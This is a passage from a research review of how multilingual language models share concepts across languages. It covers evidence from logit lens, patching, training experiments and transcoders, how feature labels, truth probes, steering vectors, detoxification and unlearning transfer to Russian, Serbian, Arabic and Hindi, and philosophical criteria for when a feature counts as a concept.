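### Models trained on more balanced text

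If the lean towards English comes from the training data, models trained on a different mix of languages should lean towards another language or none. Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, lean towards Chinese even when the model processes English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports that English is almost absent from the middle layers of LLM-jp, a model trained on English and Japanese, when it repeats Japanese words or fills gaps in Japanese sentences.

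Wu and colleagues found no dominant language in BLOOM, whose training text was relatively balanced across languages. Its middle layers mostly favoured symbols without a clear meaning. This is weak evidence for a neutral space, because *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM. The model's states for English sentences and their Chinese translations are more similar than those for unrelated sentences, which is better evidence of a common space.

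The lens shows less English in newer models with more multilingual training. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B on translations between languages other than English. English words were strong competitors in Llama-2, weaker in Aya and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. But more multilingual training does not always remove the English phase. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports an English phase in two 7B models filling gaps in Chinese sentences, although it was generally weaker in the model with multilingual training text.

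How much English researchers find also depends on the method. Bayazit and colleagues compared three on the same states:

- The ordinary logit lens showed the most English.
- The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer so that its predictions match the final ones, shifted probability towards the languages of the task.
- A third method fitted a cluster of activations for each language and calculated which cluster a state most resembled. It too found much less English than the ordinary lens.

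Each method has its own bias. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because a lens trained to predict a Chinese output could hide an English intermediate step. The clusters come from states the model forms while reading each language, so they may pick up traces of the input language even if the content lies in a common space. Bayazit and colleagues had no independent way to tell which method was right, and they ran no interventions. Their results make the amount of English in the middle layers uncertain, but the reversal in Baichuan-2 is still good evidence that the mix of training languages affects which language the model leans toward.

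### Can an English-leaning code be independent of surface form?

A bias towards English is harmless if it is the same for every concept. Suppose that the state for smallness is 10c₁ + 5e and the state for heat is 10c₂ + 5e, whether the input is English, French or Chinese. The difference between them is 10(c₁ − c₂), because the English part, 5e, cancels. The logit lens might show English words for both, but the model would distinguish the two concepts just as well without e. The code would still be independent of the words, script and language of the input.

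The lean toward English does matter if English vocabulary determines which meanings the model represents separately. A model could use one state for "léger" (not heavy) and "clair" (not dark) because both translate as "light", or it could store "small" and "tiny" as two unrelated words. In either case it would process French and Chinese input with the same code, but that code would depend on the surface form of English words.

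By this standard, the English words found in middle layers don't disqualify the common code. The mixed Dutch and English states and the sums with equal values are evidence against a code made only of English words. But most of the experiments use content that English expresses easily. Wendler and colleagues selected Chinese words that have a single-token English translation, and a model that merged meanings wherever English does could still do well on such words. To test for this merging, researchers could copy the state for the French word "léger" into a prompt that asks for a Spanish word. If the model translates "léger" into the English word "light", it should often confuse "ligero" (not heavy) with "claro" (not dark), while a code that merely leans towards English should keep them apart.

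## Training models on chosen languages to see when sharing appears

Models such as Llama and Gemma are trained on text that contains many languages, many strings shared by several languages and many translations, so studying a finished model can't show which of these causes the sharing. Researchers who train their own models can change one of them and keep the others fixed. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) did this in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* with BERT models, which learn to fill in words hidden from a sentence. They found that what a model learned in one language transferred to another even if the two languages had no vocabulary in common and their texts came from very different domains. The only requirement was that both languages used some of the same parameters in the model's top layers. Separate BERT models, each trained on a single language,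 could also be aligned after training. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* uses both findings to explain the sharing: models of different languages are similar even when trained separately, so when two languages have to use the same parameters, their representations line up during training.

Sharing therefore doesn't require anchor points, the strings that occur in both languages, but they may still help. In *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), models whose two languages had no tokens in common transferred substantially worse from English than models with some overlap. This held for every language pair, in both natural language inference and question answering.

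### How early the common space forms

Körner and colleagues ran their averaging test on 26 saved versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, from different points in its training on 4 trillion tokens. They wanted to know whether a model starts with separate concepts for each language and only later merges them. They compared the usual patch, an average over translation prompts that contain no English, with a patch from a prompt in which the model only has to copy an English word. If English concepts formed first, the English patch should work long before the average does.

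When the model had to answer in English, the English patch at first worked better than the average, but only slightly. For answers in Chinese or Russian, it was never better than the average and sometimes worse. Körner and colleagues conclude that the common space arises early and that language-specific concepts don't clearly precede it. The earliest version they tested had already been trained on about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the total, so there may have been a brief language-specific stage before that.

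The space seems to form earlier when the training data contains more text in languages other than English. In Apertus 8B, a highly multilingual model, patching already worked in the first available version, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2 7B was trained on a corpus meant to be English, which contained other languages only by accident. In that model, patching improved during training, and the English patch was generally stronger than the average.

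In EuroLLM, the language of the word to be translated mattered much less with patching than without it, which makes sense because the patch replaces the model's representation of the word. The output language still mattered. Patching helped most for English, which makes up half of the training text for most of training, less for Chinese (3 to 4%) and least for Russian (2 to 3%). So a model may have a shared representation and still be much better at expressing it in some languages than in others.

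The accuracy curves partly reflect how often the model copies foreign words unchanged, which patching reduces. Copying is most common early in training, because EuroLLM learns to copy before it learns to translate. The scoring can also mislead, since the dataset lists "wife" as the translation of "femme" and the equally good answer "woman" counts as an error.

Accuracy rose again in the last tenth of training, especially for less common languages such as Estonian and Finnish. Körner and colleagues suggest that this happened because the translated text, which had mostly paired other languages with English, now paired many languages with one another. But the share of high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, rose from 9% to 34% at the same time, and this could also have improved translation. EuroLLM was also trained on translations from the start, so we can't tell from this study whether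 a common space would have formed without them.

Körner and colleagues also limited their study to nouns because earlier work had found that function words such as "the" and "of" are often language-specific. Their results therefore concern words for which sharing is relatively likely.

### Changing the mix of languages

EuroLLM's developers chose its mix of languages, whereas Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) chose their own for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained four models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the rest was split equally among the other four languages. They trained a fifth model on only those four languages. All five models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of the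 five languages.

Harrasse and colleagues then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model and gave every feature a multilingual score. They took texts that activated the feature, usually the 100 that activated it most strongly, calculated the entropy of the share in each language, and divided it by log 5. Verma and colleagues used the same entropy to find language-associated units. The score is 1 if the texts are spread evenly over the five languages, 0.43 if they are divided equally between two, and 0 if they are all in one.

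In every mix, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model trained without English followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Multilingual features can therefore form in the middle layers without English, though English may still play a role in models trained mostly on English.

Harrasse and colleagues describe the features as highly similar across languages, but a high score doesn't show that a feature represents the same concept in each language. A feature that fires on full stops in all five languages scores 1, and so does one that fires on animals in German and on buildings in Chinese. The averages also give more weight to features that fire often, so a few very common features can strongly affect them.

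The attribution graphs are better evidence because they connect features to particular answers. For the prompt "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the graphs contained groups of multilingual features in the middle layers in all five languages. To predict the preposition after "It was a piece" or "J'ai bu une tasse" (I drank a cup), the models relied mostly on language-specific features, which is reasonable because the choice of preposition depends heavily on the language's grammar.

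The graphs contained language-specific features near the output, which fire on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off these features for one language and added those of another, words in the new language became much more likely. Getting the exact word usually required further changes or a search for the right intervention strength. These results fit the idea that the model processes much of the content with features shared across languages and that the output language is set in later layers.

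In some failures, a common feature group was missing. The model trained on 90% English couldn't give the opposite of "men" in Arabic, and its Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most other languages. Adding this group while suppressing features that copy the word "men" produced the right answer. The researchers tried intervention strengths from 1 to 30 until one worked, so the experiment shows that the features can produce the Arabic answer, but not that their absence was the main cause of the failure. The tokenizer also tends to split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers must reassemble.

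Harrasse and colleagues report that 77 to 84% of the features specific to another language are also specific to English. These figures are hard to interpret because they call a feature specific to a language only if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its texts were split exactly evenly between them.

They also call the common space a fundamental property of the architecture. This goes beyond the evidence, because their smaller, four-layer models had similar scores in every layer. Those models also learned from the same collection of children's stories translated into all five languages.

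### Testing whether sharing comes from translations

If sharing comes only from word pairs learned from translations, it should largely disappear in models trained without translations. Several experiments test this prediction, but each test is incomplete.

For *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four 1.4-billion-parameter models on English and Finnish, which are unrelated languages. Translated sentence pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5% of the 200 billion training tokens. All four models aligned the two languages to about the same degree. Their middle layers scored about 0.7 on a correlation measure that ignores linear differences between the languages, well above the scores for shuffled pairs. In layers 14 and 15 of every model, nearly 60% of neurons were of little or no use for telling the languages apart.

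Translations did have a small effect. The model trained without them had 4,666 neurons that responded selectively to Finnish, compared with about 4,500 in the others. Translations may also have sped up alignment early in training. Even in the untrained model that Leino and Tiedemann used as a control, translations had more similar representations than random pairs of sentences, possibly because the two languages share some tokens, such as those in names. A gap between translations and random pairs therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned anything.

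Leino and Tiedemann added no translated pairs to the 0% model's training text, but its web text may have contained some by accident. They also took 5% of every model's training text from the translation datasets to keep the subject matter comparable, so the 0% model may have been trained on both halves of some pairs separately.

Shao and colleagues instead removed the mixed-language documents that occur naturally on the web. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other language (French, German or Spanish), with and without these documents. To measure alignment, they took a sentence or word in one language and checked whether the most similar representation in the other language belonged to its translation. They used 3,000 sentence pairs and 2,000 word pairs.

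| Measure | All web text | Without mixed-language documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences matched, layer 12 | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Words matched, layer 6 | 40.7% | 19.7% |
| Words matched, layer 12 | 68.7% | 55.1% |
| Translation quality (BLEU) | 22.3 | 9.8 |

BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. Without mixed-language documents, the English–German model answered in German in only 44% of cases, compared with 87% for the model trained on all the text. Its German translations also lost detail. In one, a hero to "his kids and his wife" became a hero to his family and his wife. Putting back only the documents with systematic translations raised BLEU to 20.2, while putting back those that mix languages without translating raised it to just 12.4.

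Translated text therefore strengthens the links between individual words, but it doesn't seem to be their only source, since the model still matched more than half of the words without it. Sentence matching hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the languages all use the Latin alphabet, so names and numbers could help to identify a sentence's translation.

Shao and colleagues also report that removing the documents barely affected scores on tests of reasoning and comprehension. But many of these tests each use a single language, so a model could pass them without any shared representation. On some, the models scored barely above chance, such as about 52% at judging whether two German sentences were paraphrases. On a more relevant test, with a text in one language and a question in another, accuracy fell from 30.4% to 27.5%.

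Training a separate model for each language can exclude translations more completely. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared such models in nine languages. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training text. The paper measured similarity with linear CKA, which is high when sentences that lie close together in one model have translations that lie close together in the other. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. For individual words, the averages were 0.38 and 0.03.

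Zhou and colleagues then used translated sentences to find a rotation that maps the English model's states onto the German model's. They took the English model's state on a question about a country's capital, rotated it, and patched it into the German model on a different question. In most cases, the German model switched its answer to the capital the English model would have given. The method also worked with four other target languages. This is strong evidence that models can form similar relations between contents without being trained on translations.

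This doesn't show that a single model would put the two languages in the same place. The researchers used translations to find the rotation, and two sets of representations can have the same shape without coinciding, as in the example of addition with doubled numbers. Wu, Conneau and colleagues suggest that they might coincide because a single model processes both languages with the same parameters. The shuffled sentences also differ in topic, so part of the similarity may again come from a common subject.

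None of these experiments settles whether shared features require translated text. Leino and Tiedemann's training text may have contained accidental translations. Shao and colleagues filtered one document at a time, so an English article and its French translation could both remain if they were in separate documents. Zhou and colleagues compared models that never had to process two languages at once. All three studies also compared whole states or neurons, not dictionary features. *Extended Abstract for “Linguistic Universals”* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes comparing SAE features across monolingual models but reports no results.

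A more decisive experiment would be to train one model on two languages with different scripts, using texts that aren't translations of each other, and then swap features between the languages as Lindsey and colleagues did in Claude. The evidence so far counts against the strong claim that sharing consists only of memorised word pairs, but translations probably make the links between words more precise.

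### A second language changes how English concepts relate

A common space might also depend on which languages a model was trained on. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) give the example of a wedding dress, which a model might place nearer to white or to red depending on the rest of its training data. To test such effects, they trained 40 models, each with 310 million parameters and the same design and tokenizer. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages, including French, Persian, Indonesian and Chinese.

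Separately trained models use different coordinates, so the researchers first found the rotation that best matched two models' representations of 3,000 common English words. They then compared 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white and red, rice and bread, or individualism and collectivism. For contrast i, the disagreement between models A and B is

D(i) = average over concepts w of | a(w)·r(i) − b(w)·s(i) |

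Here a(w) and b(w) are the two models' states for concept w after the rotation. The vectors r(i) and s(i) have length 1 and point from one end of the contrast to the other in each model. Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random seed from this disagreement. A positive result means that adding a language changed the concepts more than repeating the training with a new seed did.

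A bilingual model must either train on less English than an English-only model or train for longer, and either difference could change how it represents concepts. So Mukherjee and colleagues matched the amount of English in some comparisons and the total amount of training in others. They ran each comparison twice, once with the same English documents and once with different ones. The last two columns give the median result across the eight languages.

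| Matched quantity | English steps (English-only, bilingual) | Total steps (English-only, bilingual) | Same documents | Different documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1,500, 1,500 | 1,500, 3,000 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Training | 3,000, 1,500 | 3,000, 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The result was positive in all 32 comparisons across the eight languages. The effect was largest on average in the middle layers, where other studies often find the most sharing. It was also present at the first checkpoint, after 500 training steps.

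The 32 results are less independent than they seem. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each bilingual condition with only one seed, and the baseline at each checkpoint comes from only three pairs of English-only runs. If those runs were unusually similar by chance, many of the differences would look larger than they should. No comparison matches both the amount of English and the total amount of training. A model trained for 1,500 steps on English and 1,500 on scrambled text would help separate the effect of a second language from the effect of more training.

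The size of the effect also depends on the measure. Averaged over the 16 comparisons with the same documents, the excess disagreement along the contrasts was 0.386 for the states inside the model and 0.014 for the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. But when Mukherjee and colleagues compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the excess was 0.015 inside the model and 0.029 for the embeddings. So a second language seems to move concepts along particular contrasts while leaving their closest neighbours much the same. The study did not test whether these changes affect what the models write.

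The second language seems to move different concepts by different amounts. A uniform shift would be harmless, and a mapping that can shift and stretch the representations as well as rotate them should remove it. With that mapping, however, the excess was even larger, at 0.580. The same English concept could also move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language.

These results are compatible with a common space. Suppose a model uses one representation of a wedding dress for both the English and the Chinese term. Training on Chinese text about wedding dresses would then affect the representation it uses in English. The representation would be independent of the input language but still shaped by the training text in both languages. A common concept therefore need not be neutral, and the English concepts of two multilingual models may differ because the models learned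 different second languages.

However, the second language could change English concepts without any sharing, just by competing for the same parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues say that their controls can't identify the mechanism. One way to find out would be to train a third model only on Chinese. If the two languages share concepts, English concepts in the English–Chinese model should tend to move towards the positions of their translations in the Chinese model. If the languages only compete for parameters, there is no particular reason to expect this shift.

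## Testing whether interpretability findings hold in other languages

If a model uses the same features for the same content in every language, what researchers learn about it in English should also be true in Serbian or Hindi. A feature that detects lies in English text should detect them in Serbian. A probe trained on the model's internal states in English should work on its states in Hindi, and a steering vector made from English sentences should have the same effect on Hindi output. Auditors rely on this whenever they examine a model in English and draw general conclusions about its behaviour.

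Trying interpretability tools in other languages also tests the claim that features are language-agnostic. A tool might fail in another language because the model has no common representation, or because the tool captured only the part of a common representation that matters in English.

### How features get their labels

An auto-interpretation label is based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly, so it is a guide only to the kinds of text those passages cover. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, publishes such labels, and researchers use them to choose which of many thousands of features to study, steer or monitor.

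The passages are probably mostly English. Karne cites figures from Common Crawl, a public web archive in which English is the main language of 40 to 45% of pages, Russian of 6 to 7% and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Taking only the strongest activations could make the imbalance worse. Suppose a feature reaches a strength of 10 on English sentences about musical instruments, 6 on Russian ones and 2 on Serbian ones, and fires only above 3. Its 20 strongest examples would all be English, and it would be labelled "musical instruments" although it never fires on Serbian text about them.

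Examples from more languages would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a list of passages where a feature fires omits those where it should have fired but didn't.

### Testing labels on Russian and Serbian text

Karne looked for such failures in the same 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. He used the four layers of Gemma 3 27B for which Neuronpedia provides labels, and had Claude Sonnet write the labels.

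The test included a feature if it fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which suggests that the feature responds to content. Another language model then discarded a third of the labels because they described something other than content, mostly spelling, formatting or particular tokens. This left between 1,072 and 2,236 feature-sentence pairs at each layer.

If the label is right, the feature should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The miss rate for a version c, such as Serbian Cyrillic, is

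miss rate(c) = (pairs in which the feature does not fire on version c of its sentence) / (all pairs)

The last column gives the miss rate for unrelated sentences, where a high rate is desirable.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Unrelated Russian sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 76.8% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 82.1% |
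| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 96.0% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 95.1% |

Features in deeper layers are more reliable than earlier ones in English but less reliable in Serbian. At layer 53, they miss the Cyrillic version almost five times as often as the English paraphrase. The two Serbian scripts have nearly the same miss rate at layer 16, but at layer 53 the rate is 35% higher for Cyrillic than for Latin (95% confidence interval 23 to 48%). Transliteration doesn't change the meaning, so this difference must come from the written form.

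The pattern is robust within the Gemma family. Karne found it again with labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with Serbian paraphrases in place of the original sentences, and in every group of topics. In the 1-billion-parameter model, features at the deepest layer he tested missed 58% of Cyrillic versions but only 6% of English paraphrases.

The miss rates rise from English to Russian to Serbian Latin to Serbian Cyrillic, which is also the estimated order of these forms from most to least common on the web. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms the model saw most often in training. This is plausible, but three languages are too few to establish it.

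### Why the gap is an upper bound

Part of the gap between Serbian and the other languages comes from how Karne selected features. Every feature in the test fires on the English original, and the English paraphrase rewords that sentence. Likewise, the Russian original rewords a Russian sentence on which the feature fires. Karne did not use Serbian sentences to select features. If he had selected features that fire on Serbian sentences, the Serbian miss rates would probably be lower and the English ones higher. He therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison of the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem because he used neither script for selection.

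However, the bound applies only to features that passed the selection, which excluded any feature that fires on an English sentence but not on its Russian paraphrase. The excluded features may well do worse in Serbian too, so an auditor who chooses a feature from English examples alone could see a higher miss rate than those in the table.

Even when a feature fails to fire, the model may still represent the content. One feature, labelled "mice", fires on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about diabetic mice, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. A more general feature, perhaps for animals, might fire instead. Karne raises this possibility but doesn't examine which other features fire.

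Sometimes the problem is the label. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly, but that the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fires on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label doesn't explain this even in English. The miss rate therefore measures how consistently a feature responds to versions of the same sentence, and only indirectly how often it misses what its label describes.

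### Monitoring with a single feature

Suppose a company monitors a model with one feature of this kind at layer 53, and that the average miss rates apply. Of 1,000 relevant texts in each form, the monitor would miss:

- 73 English texts
- 154 Russian texts
- 256 Serbian texts in Latin letters
- 346 Serbian texts in Cyrillic letters

The English figure is optimistic for new texts because it comes from paraphrases of sentences known to activate the feature. But Karne read the features only at the last token of a sentence, and a monitor that checks every token has more chances to detect the content.

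Adding a second feature might reduce the misses. If two features each miss 34.6% of Cyrillic texts and their failures are independent, both miss about 12%, or 120 of 1,000 texts. If they miss the same texts, the second feature doesn't help. Moving the monitor to layer 31 would reduce the Cyrillic misses from 346 to 226, but raise false alarms from 37 to 148 per 1,000 unrelated Cyrillic texts.

For audits, an active feature is about equally good evidence in English and Serbian Cyrillic that a sentence is relevant, but an inactive feature is much weaker evidence in Cyrillic that a sentence is unrelated. At layer 53, a feature fires on 92.7% of English paraphrases and 5.5% of unrelated English sentences, so it is about 17 times as likely to fire on relevant text. In Cyrillic, the figures are 65.4% and 3.7%, a ratio of about 18. In English, the feature is 13 times as likely to stay inactive on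 an unrelated sentence as on a relevant one, but in Cyrillic it is less than 3 times as likely.

### Probes for truth and hallucination

Probes don't depend on labels written by a language model, but they too may work only in the language of their training data. Researchers often train probes to detect true claims or hallucinations, which are false or unsupported answers from a model. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

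Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained hallucination detectors for six models on questions in English and tested them on the same questions in Arabic, and vice versa. These are the AUROC scores:

| Model | English only | Arabic only | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
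| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The detector for Phi-4-mini performs almost as well when the language changes, while the one for SILMA does worse than chance. Alansari and colleagues suggest that training on many languages aligns English and Arabic better than training focused on Arabic does, although a comparison of six models that differ in many ways isn't enough to confirm this.

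Even the successes are limited evidence of a common representation of truth. The detectors use measurements such as how much the internal state changes between layers and how confident the model is in each token, not the internal states themselves. They may therefore work in both languages because the model is uncertain in a similar way in each. Alansari and colleagues also rescaled the measurements separately for each language, so an auditor would need a collection of Arabic answers before using the English detector in Arabic.

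Changing the dataset can make a detector fail even when the language stays the same. When Alansari and colleagues trained ALLaM's detector on another set of Arabic questions and tested it on the original Arabic set, it scored 0.44, even lower than when it was trained on English. SILMA's detector scored 0.74 in the same test, so its failure between English and Arabic probably does come from the language. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) likewise found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth probes vary with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. A test of transfer between languages therefore needs a control that changes only the dataset.

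*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) reports much better transfer, with AUROC scores of 0.88 to 0.99 for probes trained on English or Hindi and tested on Hinglish, a mixture of the two. But Singh made the Hinglish questions by replacing some words in the Hindi ones, so the Hindi probes were trained on versions of the test questions. The best score comes from Mistral, which gave acceptable answers to under 1% of the 2,242 Hinglish questions, so that score depends on at most 22 acceptable answers. Singh also classified answers by the words they shared with a reference answer, so a correct answer worded differently could count as a hallucination.

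### The same truth in a different direction

A probe that works in one language can fail in another even when the model represents the content equally well in both. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three-coordinate states. In English, true claims lie at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0). A probe that reads the first coordinate separates them perfectly. In Arabic, true claims lie at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0), and false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). The English probe gives 4 and 6 for both true and false claims, so it can't distinguish them, although the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

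Something similar seems to happen in real models. Ahmad and colleagues had eight models judge 1,500 claims in eight languages. The verdicts of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.857 in English but only 0.523 in Arabic. Yet a linear probe on its internal states for the Arabic claims reached 0.871, so those states contained information about the truth that the verdicts didn't reflect.

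To correct the Arabic verdicts, Ahmad and colleagues changed the model's internal state h at the position of the answer:

h → (h − m_Arabic)·R + m_English

Here m_Arabic and m_English are the average states for claims in each language, and R is the rotation that best matches the Arabic states to those for the English translations. The researchers calculated R from 750 pairs of claims without using the true or false labels, but they used the labels to choose up to three layers at which to apply this step. Applying it raised the AUROC in Arabic to 0.841 and, on average across the eight models, closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages.

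The rotation and shift preserve all distances between states, so they can't add information about truth. Their success suggests that the model arranges true and false claims similarly in both languages but along partly different directions. A fixed SAE feature is a single direction, so it could miss such content even if the arrangement is the same in every language.

However, the difference between directions must often be small, because the verdicts were only 0.046 worse outside English when averaged over all models and languages. The correction also acts on the model's own later layers, and its success doesn't guarantee that a separate English probe would work after the same rotation.

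### Steering vectors and toxicity

Steering vectors also transfer unevenly between languages. Schut and colleagues found that English vectors often worked best even for output in other languages, while Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the steering strength for each language. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that vectors transfer well between languages with similar representations and worse as the representations become less similar.

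One way to find out which part of a vector is common is to split it. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) does this for figurative language, such as metaphor. If d is the metaphor direction for English and m the average of the metaphor directions for the other languages, the part of d that is perpendicular to m is

r = d − ((d·m)/(m·m))·m

If languages share a representation of metaphor, steering with m should produce metaphors in English, even though m was derived without English text. If r also produces metaphors, the English representation has a component that m lacks. An auditor could split a direction for deception in the same way before relying on it in a new language.

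Training can also reveal shared components. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models to prefer harmless English text over toxic English text, then tested them in 17 languages. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B.

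Li and colleagues traced the effect to neurons that both respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. The English training suppressed these neurons, which explains how a change made in English can affect Korean or Hindi. Shared neurons are better evidence of a common mechanism than a vector that happens to work in more than one language.

The effect varied across languages. In mGPT it was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech, and its strength correlated with how well the model's representations match English sentences with their translations. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) found that two other multilingual models, trained on English examples, generalised poorly to Chinese and Hindi. Li and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score toxicity in all 17 languages. If the classifier detects insults less well in some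 of them, it may miss toxic text that remains after training.

### Knowledge that survives in another language

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular facts from a trained model, for example to protect personal data. A company might remove a fact using English text, test the model only in English, and miss that it still outputs the fact in Hindi.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested cross-lingual unlearning with facts about fictional authors in five languages, including Hindi and Chinese in both their own scripts and Latin letters. They measured forgetting by the p-value of a statistical comparison and counted values above 0.1 as success. Such a value means only that the test found no significant difference, which doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the fact.

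Most methods failed even when both removal and testing were in English. In Llama 3, FLAT came close to passing in English, at 0.084, but scored almost zero in Spanish. Only UNLEARN, Lizzo and Heck's own method, passed in English in the three multilingual models they compared. It tries to find and remove the directions in the model's weights that encode the facts. The table shows the results after removal in English.

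| Language of the test | Llama 3 | Aya-23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.257 | 0.315 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.263 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 0.040 | 0.040 |

In Aya-23, Chinese followed the same pattern, with p-values of 0.153 in Latin letters and 0.046 in Chinese characters. In Devanagari, the removal raised the p-values from practically zero, but not enough to pass the test.

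Lizzo and Heck see this as evidence of a common store of facts with additional components for each script. They also separated the directions that all languages share from those specific to one language. Removing the shared directions made the models lose the facts in every language, while removing a language's own directions mainly affected that language. Both kinds of direction therefore seem necessary for expressing a fact.

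However, shared tokens could explain some of the pattern. An invented author's name may look the same in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but not in Devanagari or Chinese characters. If UNLEARN partly weakens the link between the spelling of a name and the facts about that author, it will work best in the versions that share the spelling. Using names that are spelled differently in every version would test this.

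Removing facts in English can also lower a model's performance in other languages. Llama 3's general performance fell by about 3% in English, 14% in Spanish and 31% in Devanagari Hindi. Testing only in English would miss both the facts that survive in other languages and most of this loss.

### What an auditor can assume

It is reasonable to try a feature, probe or vector found in English in another language, and a positive result deserves attention. Claims of absence, such as that a model's states contain no sign of deception, that training has removed its toxic behaviour or that it no longer stores a fact, need a separate test in each language and script. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that safety methods developed in English often work less well in languages with little training data or complex word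 forms.

The test requires texts known to contain the relevant content, preferably checked by native speakers, and texts on similar subjects that don't contain it. If the true miss rate is about 35%, roughly 350 relevant texts are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The auditor should also set the alarm threshold separately for each language, since a feature or probe may respond to the same content more weakly in one language than in another.

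The features in Karne's test track content across languages, but how reliably they do so depends on the written form. Their miss rates for the two Serbian scripts were 34.6% and 25.6%. These rates should be equal if the features depended only on content. If the features only detected English and Russian strings, they should miss Serbian Cyrillic sentences almost as often as unrelated ones, which they miss 96% of the time at layer 53.

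The model may understand Cyrillic text less well, so that the content sometimes never reaches a representation that all languages otherwise share. Or it may understand the text but represent the content with other features. The nearly equal miss rates at layer 16 favour the second explanation, because they suggest that the model recognises the content about equally well in both scripts before the difference appears. But features at that layer also fire on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, so they may require only a rough idea of the content. Researchers could decide between the explanations by asking the model questions about the Cyrillic sentences that its features miss. Correct answers would show that the model still represents the content in a form that the features don't capture.

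## Philosophical arguments about when a shared feature is a concept

At layer 53 of Gemma 3 27B, the features that Karne tested activate on about 65% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences they should track and about 4% of unrelated ones. They correlate strongly with content, but correlation alone does not show that a model has a concept, since smoke correlates with fire and has no concept of it. Brinkmann and colleagues claim more than a correlation when they suggest that the common language inside models may consist of concepts rather than English words. Whether the experiments support this depends partly on what a concept is, and philosophers have proposed several tests.

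### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and turns them into experiments on language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

- it carries information about the property (information)
- the model uses that information to perform its task (use)
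- it could, at least in principle, get the property wrong (misrepresentation)

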